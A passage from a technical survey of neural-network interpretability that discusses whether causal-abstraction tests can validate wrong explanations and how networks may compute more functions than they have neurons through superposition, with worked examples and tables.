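A linear map can also pass the test with an explanation that looks wrong. Suppose we add a third neuron, n₃ = x, to the adding network and connect it to no later layer. The output is still n₁ + n₂. We again propose that the network first computes T = y + z and then adds x. This time a linear map works. It takes T to be n₁ + n₂ − n₃ and x to be n₃, and it keeps n₂ as it is. On (1, 2, 3) the neurons hold 3, 3 and 1, so T is 5. If we set T to 11, its value on (4, 5, 6), and hold n₂ and n₃ fixed, n₁ has to become 9. The network then outputs 9 + 3 = 12, and the algorithm outputs 1 + 11 = 12. They agree on every other swap too, although no neuron holds y + z and n₃ does not affect the output.

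This map stretches the space as well as rotating it. A pure rotation gives 10 for the same swap, so it fails. But if the idle neuron holds 10x instead of x, a rotation gives 11.97, which rounds to the right answer.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that a wrong explanation can pass the causal test in real language models. A parasite feature joins two unrelated directions in a layer's activations. One separates the inputs into two kinds, and the other controls some part of the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can join any two such directions and pass the test if each kind of input is tightly clustered compared with the distance a swap has to cover. Under stricter conditions, a rotation can do it too.

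They demonstrated it with a rule that no competent speaker of English follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, they found a map under which swapping the subject's gender changed the number of the verb. The map was a rotation followed by a linear change to only two coordinates, so it was barely more flexible than the rotations researchers normally use.

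Nobody would propose that rule as an explanation, but researchers had proposed the one in their other example. When a person adds 27 and 64, the units add up to 11, so they carry a 1 to the tens. A published benchmark for interpretability methods suggested that a language model might have a variable for this carry. If it does, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing carries over, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, but the slightly more flexible map found one.

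Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions that the map used. The model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The model therefore hardly seems to need those dimensions, though they acknowledge that this is not conclusive, since language models can compensate for missing parts. Further evidence is that they could use the same separation between inputs to shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which has nothing to do with carrying.

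What they prove is that the maps exist. Whether the resulting features are false is partly a matter of judgement, because it depends on the two directions being "causally independent", which they define only informally. A similar argument began in 2023, when Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that swaps along a direction can activate a pathway that is normally dormant. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including Geiger and Icard, replied that a swap isn't misleading merely because part of it lies along directions that later layers ignore. (Geiger is an author of both the reply and the published version of the warning.)

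### Testing on new inputs and preferring simple maps

Another reply is to require that a map work on inputs unlike those used to train it. The map in the XOR example covers only combinations of four known inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the maps in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. They also found that the trained map for the mango task scored poorly when the test sentences contained different names from the training sentences.

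They saw memorisation more directly when they tried to match the network for pairs to a strange algorithm that copies the first item and does everything else in one step. Every type of map scored about 50% on this yes-or-no task. A nonlinear map trained on only 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those examples, but with 1.28 million it never passed 55%, even on its training examples. They conclude that the map was probably too small to memorise so many.

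However, an ordinary test set isn't strict enough. The maps that matched random networks also scored well on examples they had not seen, because those examples resembled the training data. The parasite features passed the test on held-out examples too. Researchers therefore have to test on inputs that differ systematically from the training data, for example by using new names, and no general rule determines which differences are enough.

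One could also prefer the simplest map that works. As the larger Pythia model trained, simpler maps became sufficient, and maps of only one or two layers eventually reached a perfect score. This suggests running the same search on an untrained copy of the network as a check. If a map of the same size does just as well there, its success is not evidence about what the network has learned.

This still leaves a choice between, for example, a simple map with 90% accuracy and a complex one with 99%. Researchers who faced the same problem with probes tried measuring how much a probe could memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and counting the bits needed to describe it. According to Sutter and colleagues, they never settled the question. In the theory of Geiger and colleagues, an explanation can be faithful to a degree, which helps to describe such cases, but degrees of faithfulness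 are not directly comparable between maps that differ in flexibility.

### Many explanations of one tiny network

More than one explanation may meet a fixed standard of evidence. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the standard. To find out how often several do, they trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough for a computer to enumerate the candidate explanations.

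Méloux and colleagues tested the two main ways in which researchers work. Some researchers first locate a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, and then interpret its neurons. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, there were 535.8 ways to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, consistently with their activations, which makes about 45,500 explanations in total.

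Others begin with an algorithm and look for the neurons that hold its variables, as in causal abstraction. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms by hand and found that both fitted, with a combined 159 different placements in the network that had an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

A circuit from a similar network shows where some of the extra readings come from. Its output neuron receives signals from two neurons, whose values we call P and Q.

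| Input bits | P | Q | Correct output | Reading 1: "not P" | Reading 2: "Q and not P" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| none | 0 | 0 | none | 1 | 0 |

The readings differ only when P and Q are both 0, which no input produces. But a swap can produce this state by taking P from the input (0, 1) and leaving Q at its value on (1, 1). At most one reading can match the network's output in that state. So some of the 45,500 explanations would probably fail a causal test, which the circuit method did not apply.

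The 159 placements are more troubling for causal abstraction, since each of them passed such a test. But the test was weaker than the full theory, because the accuracy score covers one variable at a time. Méloux and colleagues note that causal abstraction also requires accounting for the parts of the network that an explanation leaves out. Full causal abstraction might therefore rule out some of the 159, but their experiment doesn't show how many.

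The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. They repeated the experiment with logic gates of several kinds, using two hidden layers of two to five neurons:

| Method | Median number of explanations, 2 neurons per layer | Median number, 5 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. The search skipped the densest circuits, so the circuit counts are, if anything, too low.

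These complete or partial counts are for particular networks and do not prove anything about networks in general. It is unclear what happens in a language model. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, which suggests that a network with more to compute has fewer possible explanations. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

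### Does there have to be one explanation?

Picking the smallest circuit does not solve the problem. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, simplicity did not single out one explanation, and they ask whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it needs one more neuron. They suggest using stricter tests based on the full theory of causal abstraction, or gathering several kinds of evidence for each explanation, as in neuroscience.

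We could also accept that a network has several correct explanations. Physicists can describe the same motion using forces or energy without asking which description is the real one. Some recent theory assumes that explanations are not unique. Sun and Toneva note that there may be many alignment maps between a given network and a given algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that, unless the abstraction is constructive, two models can agree under interventions without our knowing where the detailed model represents each variable of the simpler one.

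Whether several explanations are acceptable depends on what we want them for. Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly by arguing that its explanations let researchers predict and control a network. By that standard, the algorithm that computes y + z first is a good explanation of the adding network with the idle neuron, because it correctly predicts the result of every swap.

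Deleting the idle neuron n₃ does not settle the matter either. The output on (1, 2, 3) stays at 6, but the algorithm also predicts 6, because under the linear map the deletion changes T from 5 to 6 and x from 1 to 0. The unchanged output therefore does not show that the network never used the x stored there. A defender can call this a change of coordinates. A critic can reply that the network has a neuron for x + y and none for y + z, and that an explanation should respect this. No theorem decides between them, because they disagree about whether a network's neurons have a special status or are just one set of coordinates among many.

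## How can a network compute more functions than it has neurons?

The networks in the last two sections had at least as many neurons as the algorithm had variables, but a language model may have far more features than neurons. A large layer can store the extra features, as in the triangle example, with very few neurons per feature. Computing with them takes considerably more.

### Why storage is cheap

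To see how many nearly perpendicular directions fit into a space of 1,000 dimensions, suppose each direction is a list of 1,000 entries, each +1 or −1, scaled to length 1. The dot product of two directions is then the number of places where their signs agree minus the number where they differ, all divided by 1,000. If they agree in 500 places, the dot product is 0 and they are perpendicular. If they agree in 600, it is 0.2 and the angle between them is about 78 degrees.

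Suppose we choose every sign by tossing a coin. Two lists will agree in about 500 places, give or take 16, so their dot product will typically be about 0.03 in size. For it to reach 0.2 in size, the lists would have to agree in at least 600 places or at most 400, which has a chance of less than one in 240 million. Twenty thousand lists form about 200 million pairs, so the expected number of pairs whose dot product reaches 0.2 in size is less than one. Some choice of 20,000 lists must therefore have no such pair. The same argument for 2,000 dimensions gives 400 million directions, so doubling the dimensions squares the number of directions.

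Mathematicians have known results of this kind since the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) uses the lemma to show that a network can represent m features with as few as about log m neurons.

As in the triangle, reading a feature also picks up a little of every other feature that is present. With five others present, the error is typically about 0.07. In the worst case it is close to 1, the size of the signal.

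The question goes back to Anthropic's 2022 toy models. Elhage and colleagues claimed only that networks can compute in superposition "at least in certain limited cases", such as their absolute-value network. They left open how much a network could compute this way and by what method.

### The AND of every pair

Suppose each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), and the task is to compute the AND of every pair. One neuron can compute the AND of A and B as ReLU(A + B − 1), which is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Computing every pair of 1,000 features this way would take 499,500 neurons, but a text with five features present would activate only ten of them.

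*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to use this idleness. The idea first appeared in *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, a lightly edited set of the researchers' private notes posted on a forum. In the construction, each neuron adds up a random subset of the features, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it outputs 0 unless at least two of its features are present. To get the AND of features A and B, we average the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets include both.

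Suppose that five neurons, n₁ to n₅, all read A and B. In addition, n₁ reads C, n₂ reads D, n₃ reads E, n₄ reads F, and n₅ reads G and H.

| Features present | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ | n₅ | Average | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
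| G and H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

When A and C are present, n₁ receives 2, subtracts 1 and outputs 1, although B is absent. It outputs the same value when A and B are present, so the output of n₁ alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases. The other four neurons output 0, so the average is 0.2, which is still closer to 0 than to 1. With fifty neurons and one of them disturbed, the error would be 0.02.

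The network needs fewer neurons because it uses each one for many pairs. The neuron n₅ reads four features, so it also helps to compute A with G, A with H, B with G, B with H, and G with H. A neuron that reads 100 features contributes to 4,950 pairs.

Reading 499,500 ANDs takes 499,500 different averages, but these need no extra neurons. Each average is a linear operation that a later layer can build into its own weights, and that layer needs to read only the pairs it uses. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of small networks trained on this task, makes the same point. The number of neurons is the limit because neurons supply the nonlinear step, and the averages stand in for whatever probe or later layer needs the results.

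### How many neurons this takes

Suppose the layer has d neurons and each reads any given feature with probability p. On average, p²d neurons read both A and B. A fraction p of those also read any given third feature, so when that feature is present it raises their average by about p. We therefore want p to be small, but not so small that too few neurons are left to average over. In the table, about ten neurons read each pair of the 1,000 features.

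| Neurons in the layer | Probability p | Features each neuron reads | Error from one extra feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 316 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 32 | 0.03 |

With 100 neurons, the method fails once two extra features are present with A, because the average is then about 0.63 even though B is absent. With 10,000 neurons, it works well on a typical pair and uses one neuron for every fifty pairs.

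A theorem has to cover every pair, though, and if pairs have ten neurons in common on average, about 20 of the 499,500 pairs will have none. Hänni and colleagues therefore increase p to log² m ÷ √d, where m is the number of features, which gives each pair about log⁴ m neurons in common. They prove that, for large m and a fixed limit on how many features are present at once, a single layer can make every AND readable to within any chosen error ε. The number of neurons required grows only as a power of log m. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives this number as log⁸ m ÷ ε², up to a constant.

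In this version, each feature has its own input. A layer in the middle of a language model instead receives features that are already in superposition, so every feature it reads comes with an error of about 1/√d. In a rough calculation with p about 1/√d, each neuron reads about m/√d features and collects an error from each. Random errors partly cancel, so the total grows with the square root of their number and is about √(m/√d) × 1/√d. This is less than 1 only if d is greater than m^(2/3).

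Hänni and colleagues give this scale in their abstract, stating that about m^(2/3) neurons are enough, up to logarithmic factors, even when the inputs are in superposition. One of their theorems gives the smaller figure of √m for a specially constructed encoding of the inputs, but their result on deep networks again has the exponent 2/3.

For 1,000 features, m^(2/3) is 100, against 499,500 pairs, but that doesn't mean 100 neurons are enough. In the rough calculation, each of the 100 neurons reads 100 features with an error of about 0.1 apiece, so the total error is about 1, as large as the signal. Each pair also has only one neuron on average, so averaging across neurons can't reduce the error. The logarithmic factors have to make up for both problems, and they are very large at this size. Since log² 1,000 is about 48, the construction in the proof would require a probability greater than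 1 in any layer with fewer than about 2,300 neurons. The value of log⁸ 1,000 is 5.2 million, about ten times the number of pairs.

Nobody has claimed that these factors are the best possible, and the typical pair in the table above needs far less. The theorem describes what happens as m grows and does not guarantee a saving at 1,000 features. At a million features, log⁸ m is about 1.3 billion and there are 500 billion pairs, so even the unimproved formula gives a large saving.

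### Random weights can do it too

A layer that nobody has designed or trained can also compute these ANDs. Suppose four neurons have these weights on A and B, with no constant to subtract: n₁ has +1 and +1, n₂ has +1 and −1, n₃ has −1 and +1, and n₄ has −1 and −1. The AND of A and B is then half of n₁ − n₂ − n₃ + n₄.

| Features present | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
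| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In a wide layer with random weights, about a quarter of the neurons have each of the four possible sign patterns for any given pair of features. The weights vary in size and other features add noise, but these effects average out with enough neurons. Hänni and colleagues prove that when each feature has its own input, about 1/ε² neurons are enough for an error of ε, up to logarithmic factors.

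Hänni and colleagues offer this as theoretical evidence that real networks may compute in this way, since training starts from random weights. The result is also a reason to distrust probes. If a probe can read the AND of any two features from a random layer, then reading it from a trained network is no evidence that the network learned it or uses it. The same goes for XOR, which equals A + B − 2 × (A AND B) and so can be read whenever the AND can. They suggest that this could explain why probes in Samuel Marks's (2024) experiments could read XORs of arbitrary concepts from language models. The untrained networks in the previous section posed a similar problem for alignment maps, but those maps were powerful nonlinear functions, whereas a probe here needs only a weighted sum.

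### Cleaning up between layers

An error of 0.2 does little harm if we only want to read the answer, but it can grow exponentially with depth if later layers compute with that answer. According to Adler and Shavit, this is why the first version of the theory covered only a single layer.

The solution is to round with the function 3 × ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3 × ReLU(x − 2/3), which is 0 for every x up to 1/3 and 1 for every x from 2/3 upwards. It turns the 0.2 in the table of five neurons into 0 and the 1.2 into 1. But applying it to each feature separately would take two neurons per feature, and the point of superposition is to have fewer neurons than features.

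Hänni and colleagues instead round mixtures of features. They assign each feature to a small random set of neurons, with a random plus or minus sign for each neuron in the set. Each neuron then adds up its features' readings with those signs. Few features are present at once, so the correct total is nearly always 0, 1 or −1. Rounding the computed total to the nearest whole number therefore removes the errors of all its features together.

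For example, suppose a neuron adds A and D and subtracts C and F, and only A is present. The correct total is 1. If the readings are 1.10 for A, −0.05 for D, 0.08 for C and 0.04 for F, the total is 1.10 − 0.05 − 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.93, which rounds to 1. The function that rounds such totals is a staircase from −2 to 2, which takes eight ReLUs however many features there are.

Rounding gives the wrong answer if the combined errors exceed 1/3, or if several present features share a neuron and the correct total falls outside the staircase. The random assignment makes such collisions rare, and each feature has many neurons, so a few wrong ones have little effect. Some error remains after rounding because the features are still in superposition and overlap a little when the next layer reads them. If s is the largest number of features present at once, each rounding layer brings the error back to about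 √(s/d), however many layers came before. With d = 10,000 neurons and s = 4, the error is about 0.02.

A network can therefore alternate between computing and rounding. A logical circuit is built from gates, which are simple operations such as AND or OR on two values. Hänni and colleagues prove that a network with 2L layers and about m^(2/3) × s² neurons per layer, up to logarithmic factors, can imitate a circuit with L layers and m gates per layer. The circuit must have at most s true values in every layer, and the network may fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. Ignoring s and the logarithmic factors, a network with d neurons per layer can imitate a circuit with about d^1.5 gates per layer, so 10,000 neurons correspond to about a million gates.

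If ten values are true at once, the factor s² is 100 and the formula gives a million neurons for a million gates, so it gives fewer neurons than gates only for larger circuits.

A single layer can compute every pair, while a deep network manages only about d^1.5 gates per layer. The all-pairs task never changes, so the same random layer always works, and each readout selects the pairs it needs. A particular circuit has particular gates, so the network's weights have to encode which ones they are and put the results where the next layer can use them. Adler and Shavit use this observation to derive a lower bound on the number of neurons.

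Some evidence suggests that language models correct errors in a comparable way, though Hänni and colleagues call it weak. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel altered activations in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and found that its output barely changed until the alterations were large enough. Hänni and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory covers only features that are either present or absent, and assumes that few are present at once. They say their whole picture of computation could be "thoroughly confused".

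### Packing whole circuits into one network

Logic gates are a small part of what a language model might compute. Lucius Bushnaq and Mendel extended the idea to arbitrary small networks in *Circuits in Superposition*, a post about work done at the research organisation Apollo Research. They consider a large network that must perform the tasks of many small ones, such as recalling capital cities or closing brackets, when any given text needs only a few of them. As before, several neurons in the large network represent each neuron of a small network, each neuron in the large network helps represent many such neurons, and later layers read a small network's neuron by averaging.

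Some of the original calculations were wrong, because they underestimated how errors build up over several layers. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, corrected them with a slightly different construction. If the large network has D neurons per layer, each small circuit has d, and at most z circuits run at once, the largest number of circuits is about

T = D² ÷ (z² × d²),

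up to logarithmic factors. Without superposition, the large network could hold D ÷ d circuits, each with its own neurons. With D = 10,000, d = 10 and z = 5, that is 1,000 circuits, while the formula gives 40,000. The logarithm matters here too. In the worst case, the error is already as large as the signal at about 4,700 circuits, so a safe number would be lower again.

The limit has the form D² ÷ d² because a layer of the large network has D² weights and a layer of each small circuit has d². Doubling the large network's width therefore quadruples the number of circuits, whereas it roughly squares the number of stored directions. In effect, the number of weights limits the number of circuits, rather than the number of neurons. This agrees with a simple argument about information, since the large network's weights have to specify what every circuit does.

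The limit comes from an error that takes two layers to appear. A running circuit shares some neurons with idle circuits, so the idle circuits receive a faint false signal in the first layer. In the second layer, the idle circuits' weights multiply these signals and add some of the result to the running circuit's neurons. Each contribution is tiny, but every idle circuit that received a false signal adds one. Linsefors and Bushnaq point out that an experiment with only one computing layer will miss this error, which is the largest of all. The result on pairwise ANDs concerns a single computing layer, so it is too optimistic as a guide to deep networks.

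To keep the leak small, Linsefors and Bushnaq require each idle circuit to be unaffected by small amounts of noise. ReLU makes this possible because a neuron whose input is far enough below zero still outputs 0 despite a little noise. Noise can then pass only through the neurons that running circuits use. Otherwise, each layer would multiply the error by √(Td/D), where T is the number of circuits.

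### Trying it with real numbers

The follow-up *Rotations in Superposition* tests the corrected construction with weights set by hand. The large network had 1,000 neurons per layer and held 557 circuits of four neurons each, which would have needed 2,228 neurons on their own. Each circuit had to rotate a point in the plane by its own fixed angle, five times in a row, but only if an on/off variable was 1. The variable was necessary because an ordinary rotation responds to every input, however small, and so cannot ignore noise.

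The researchers divided the 1,000 neurons into four blocks of 250, one for each neuron of a small circuit, and gave every circuit six neurons in each block. Two circuits could share at most one neuron per block, so no pair of neurons in a block could belong to more than one circuit. Six neurons form 15 pairs, and a block contains 31,125 pairs, so at most 2,075 circuits could fit. The researchers' method, which spaces the neurons using prime numbers, fit 557 circuits.

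They compared the errors with those from always guessing the average answer. The average circuit beat this baseline for the first three rotations, or the first four when only one circuit was running. Some circuits did much worse than average:

| Circuits running at once | Rotations for which all 557 circuits beat guessing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 |

The theory predicted the errors well while they were small, but in later layers the errors grew faster than predicted. Once the noise was large enough to switch on neurons that should have stayed at 0, those neurons let through more noise, which switched on still more neurons. The researchers call this a seizure.

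In a reply to a reader, one of the researchers wrote that the theory works when T × (d/D)² is below about 0.004. For this network, that allows 250 circuits, the same number that would fit if the circuits shared no neurons. The test therefore supports the calculation only where superposition gains nothing. If the same threshold held for a network with 10,000 neurons per layer, it would allow 25,000 circuits, compared with 2,500 without sharing, but the researchers were working at a size that would run on a laptop. Extra rounding layers might also help, though they need values that come in fixed steps, so they would suit the on/off variable but not a rotated point.

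*Rotations in Superposition* reports that many people assume a network can run exponentially many independent computations because it can store exponentially many features. The paper attributes this misunderstanding to toy models of storage. It also expresses doubt that any real model comes close to the theoretical limit of about one circuit per weight.

This raises the question of how language models store so many facts. One tentative answer is that many of the facts are not independent. A model that stores "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "the capital of France is Paris" has to produce the same word in both cases, so the two facts could share neurons, as part of one general circuit for texts that continue with "Paris". Recalling a fact may also take fewer steps than five rotations, so errors would have less time to build up.

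## How far can this packing go, and do trained networks do it?

Adler and Shavit proved the first lower bounds on the size of a network that computes in superposition. They did this by counting the tasks that the network's weights might have to specify.

### Counting the possible tasks

Suppose a network receives 100 features and has to compute the AND of 100 particular pairs. There are 4,950 pairs, so the number of ways to choose 100 of them is

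(4,950 × 4,949 × … × 4,851) ÷ (100 × 99 × … × 1).

The first product has 100 factors close to 4,900. Each contributes about 12.26 bits (log₂ 4,900), for a total of 1,226 bits. Subtracting the second product's 525 bits leaves 701, so there are about 2^701 possible tasks.

Now take one network design that can perform any of these tasks, depending on its parameter settings. Different tasks need different settings, because identical networks give identical answers. Fewer than 2^691 settings can be described in 690 bits or less, so fewer than one task in a thousand can have a description that short. Adler and Shavit present the proof as a way of sending messages. Alice turns a message into a choice of task and sends Bob only the network's parameters. Bob runs the network on every input, works out which task it performs, and recovers the message. If the parameters were usually shorter than the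 message, Alice could compress arbitrary messages, which is impossible.

The proof doesn't depend on the activation function or on how the neurons connect. It covers almost all tasks, but not regular ones, such as pairing each feature with the next one around a circle, because they have much shorter descriptions. The counting argument also doesn't limit the all-pairs task, since there is only one way to choose all 4,950 pairs.

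At 8 bits per parameter, 701 bits fill 88 parameters. A layer of n neurons that reads n numbers has n² weights, so ten neurons would be enough. The limit is weak at this size, but it grows with the number of results. Adler and Shavit's main bound also requires each result to appear at a fixed place in the output, which removes the division from the formula and leaves all 1,226 bits. In general, m′ results require on the order of m′ log m′ parameters, or about √(m′ log m′) neurons if the number of layers and the bits per parameter stay fixed. For a million results, specifying their order alone takes 18.5 million bits, which would fill a layer of about 1,500 neurons. Conversely, n neurons can compute at most about n² ÷ log n results.

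Real networks make mistakes, so a bound that allowed none would tell us little about them. But if only 100 of the 4,950 pairs matter, a network that always outputs zeros is right on 98% of the inputs with exactly two features present, so Adler and Shavit consider only the 100 inputs that each switch on one of the chosen pairs. If the network may be wrong on up to 10 of these, two tasks that differ on more than 20 of them still can't share the same parameters, because the network would make more than 10 mistakes on at least one task. At least 80! of the possible orders of the 100 results differ from one another by that much, so the network still needs about 395 bits.

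The bound is weaker when the order of the results doesn't matter. If errors are also allowed, Adler and Shavit prove only that the number of bits grows in proportion to m′. They acknowledge that their sharpest results may overstate the limit for such tasks.

Applying the bound to a language model is harder, since a trained model is a single function, and the proof counts the many functions that one architecture can compute with different parameters. Adler and Shavit suggest imagining the same architecture trained separately on different orderings of a text of r words. They don't prove that sufficiently different orderings always give substantially different models, but if they did, the parameters would need on the order of r log r bits.

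### How close a construction comes

Adler and Shavit also built a network that needs about √m′ × log m′ neurons, which is √(log m′) times their lower bound. For a million results, that factor is about 4.5, ignoring the constants that both formulas omit. In parameters, the gap is a factor of log m′, or about 20.

Hänni and colleagues give each input feature its own random set of neurons. For features that appear in few ANDs, Adler and Shavit instead give each AND its own set of neurons and send both of its inputs there. For example, A AND B might use neurons n₁ to n₃, while C AND D uses n₃ to n₅. Each neuron again subtracts 1 from its total and applies ReLU.

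| Features present | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ | n₅ | Average for A AND B | Average for C AND D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| C and D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |

The shared neuron n₃ causes every error in the table, and rounding removes all of them. A feature that appears in thousands of ANDs would spread noise over thousands of such sets, so the construction uses other methods for heavy features, meaning those that appear in more than m′^(1/4) results (about 32 for a million results).

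Ignoring logarithmic factors, computing a million results takes about 1,000 neurons with this method and 10,000 with the method Hänni and colleagues give for deep networks. But the basic version assumes that at most two features are present at once. Allowing v features multiplies the number of neurons by about v × 2^v, which is 10,240 when v is ten, so the saving disappears. Some limit on the number of features present is probably unavoidable. Adler and Shavit cite a remark by the complexity theorist Ryan Williams that even slight packing in a single layer, without any such limit, would refute a well-known conjecture about how fast a computer can search a list for two perpendicular vectors.

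The size a network needs also depends on what counts as success. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, study a stored vector that holds m features in random directions, with k present at once. One output unit for each pair reads the vector and reports whether both features are there. They calculate how many dimensions the vector needs, as a multiple of k log m, when k is very small compared with m:

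| Requirement | Unit fires above 1.5 | Unit fires above the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The expected number of wrong outputs goes to zero | 16 | 4 |
| All outputs are right, with probability going to 1 | 8 | 2 |

The two requirements differ because pairs share features. One misread feature can cause errors in every pair it belongs to, so errors tend to occur together. If one text in a thousand produces 5,000 errors and the rest produce none, the average is five errors per text, even though 99.9% of texts have no errors. Raising the threshold helps because pairs with only one feature present far outnumber pairs with both, and a higher threshold is farther from the larger group.

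### A toy model that did something else

In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues published a small trained network that seemed to compute in superposition. It had 50 neurons and had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, most of which were zero at any one time. It had a lower error than the obvious solution, which is to compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the other 50. An ignored input, when present, lies anywhere between −1 and 1, so its average squared error is 1/6, and the obvious solution's average over all 100 is 1/12, or 0.0833.

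Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a detail of the design. The network first placed its 100 inputs along random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A bypass, called a residual connection, carried them past the neurons to the output. The network's target was ReLU(x) + x, and the bypass was there to supply the x. But random directions are not exactly perpendicular, so each output also picked up a little of every other input. The neurons therefore had two jobs, computing ReLU(x) and correcting the leak. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the whole model is equivalent to a simpler one, without the bypass, that learns

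y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the mixing matrix M contains the corrections.

This let them vary M directly. With M set to zero, the network did no better than the obvious solution on sparse inputs. It did better when M was taken from the original design or filled with random numbers of a similar size. As they increased the size of the random numbers, the error fell steadily until the standard deviation reached about 0.03, then rose. They also took a network trained with a mixing matrix and continued training it without one. Its error went straight back to that of the obvious solution, so the improvement depended on keeping the matrix.

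Bhagat and colleagues found that the trained neurons mostly read and wrote along the 50 directions in which the mixing was strongest. To test whether this explained the result, they built a network by hand from M alone, using as weights two thinner matrices whose product approximates M, one of them with no negative entries. This network beat the obvious solution over a range of mixing sizes, and its error rose and fell in the same way as the trained network's. But its error never got as low, its weights were less sparse, and they did not estimate how much of the result it explains. The evidence that the advantage depends on mixing is therefore strong, but the account of how the network uses the mixing is incomplete. The comparison with 0.0833 is slightly unfair because that figure is for targets without mixing, as Bhagat and colleagues acknowledge.

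### Changing the penalty for large errors

Stefan Heimersheim, one of the researchers behind that result, then helped find a version of the task that does seem to produce computation in superposition. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the bypass and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of its errors instead of the square.

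To see why this might matter, suppose a network can either ignore half the functions, with an error of 1 on each of those and 0 on the rest, or share neurons, with an error of 0.8 on every function. Ignoring half gives a lower average squared error, 0.5 compared with 0.64. Sharing gives a lower average fourth power of the error, 0.41 compared with 0.5.

With squared errors, the network again learned half the functions and ignored the rest. With fourth powers, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 1/26 that of the best baseline without superposition. Every exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, gave the same kind of solution.

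Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could also explain most of what the network does. Each input activates a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to between 10 and 12 codes. The output weights approximately undo the encoding. For each pair of inputs with codes of equal length, they put the first input's activation values on the second input's neurons, and the output always switched to the second input. So the set of active neurons identifies the input. A network with the same codes and only three adjustable numbers had a loss 1.13 times that of the trained network, and codes designed by hand did about as well.

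This is close to the sparse random codes of Hänni and colleagues, although their theory concerns yes-or-no features and this network computes continuous values. The result depends on the penalty used in training, and language models are trained with a different one, based on the probability they gave to the correct next word.

### Codes in networks trained on logic

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) looked for codes in weights instead of activations. They call their approach combinatorial because they look mainly at which weights are positive, negative or close to zero. They trained small networks on logical formulas, such as "inputs 3 and 11 are both true, or inputs 9 and 13 are both true, or …".

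One network with 16 inputs and 16 neurons was trained on a formula of eight pairs. Its raw weights looked random. But when paired inputs were placed next to each other and only the neurons that push the answer towards "true" were kept, the two inputs of each pair had nearly identical weights. Inputs 3 and 11, for example, share a code of six neurons. Other neurons respond when only one member of a pair is present, and push the answer towards "false". The formula could be recovered from the weights alone by matching each input with the one whose weights were most similar in size. This almost always worked when the network had enough training data to learn the formula properly.

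Adler and Shavit cite this as evidence that their construction emerges from ordinary training. It shows that training produces the codes, but it is much weaker evidence that training packs in more results than there are neurons, because there were enough neurons to give each of the eight pairs its own. Adler and colleagues suggest that overlapping codes appear anyway because they far outnumber codes that don't overlap, so training is more likely to end up at one.

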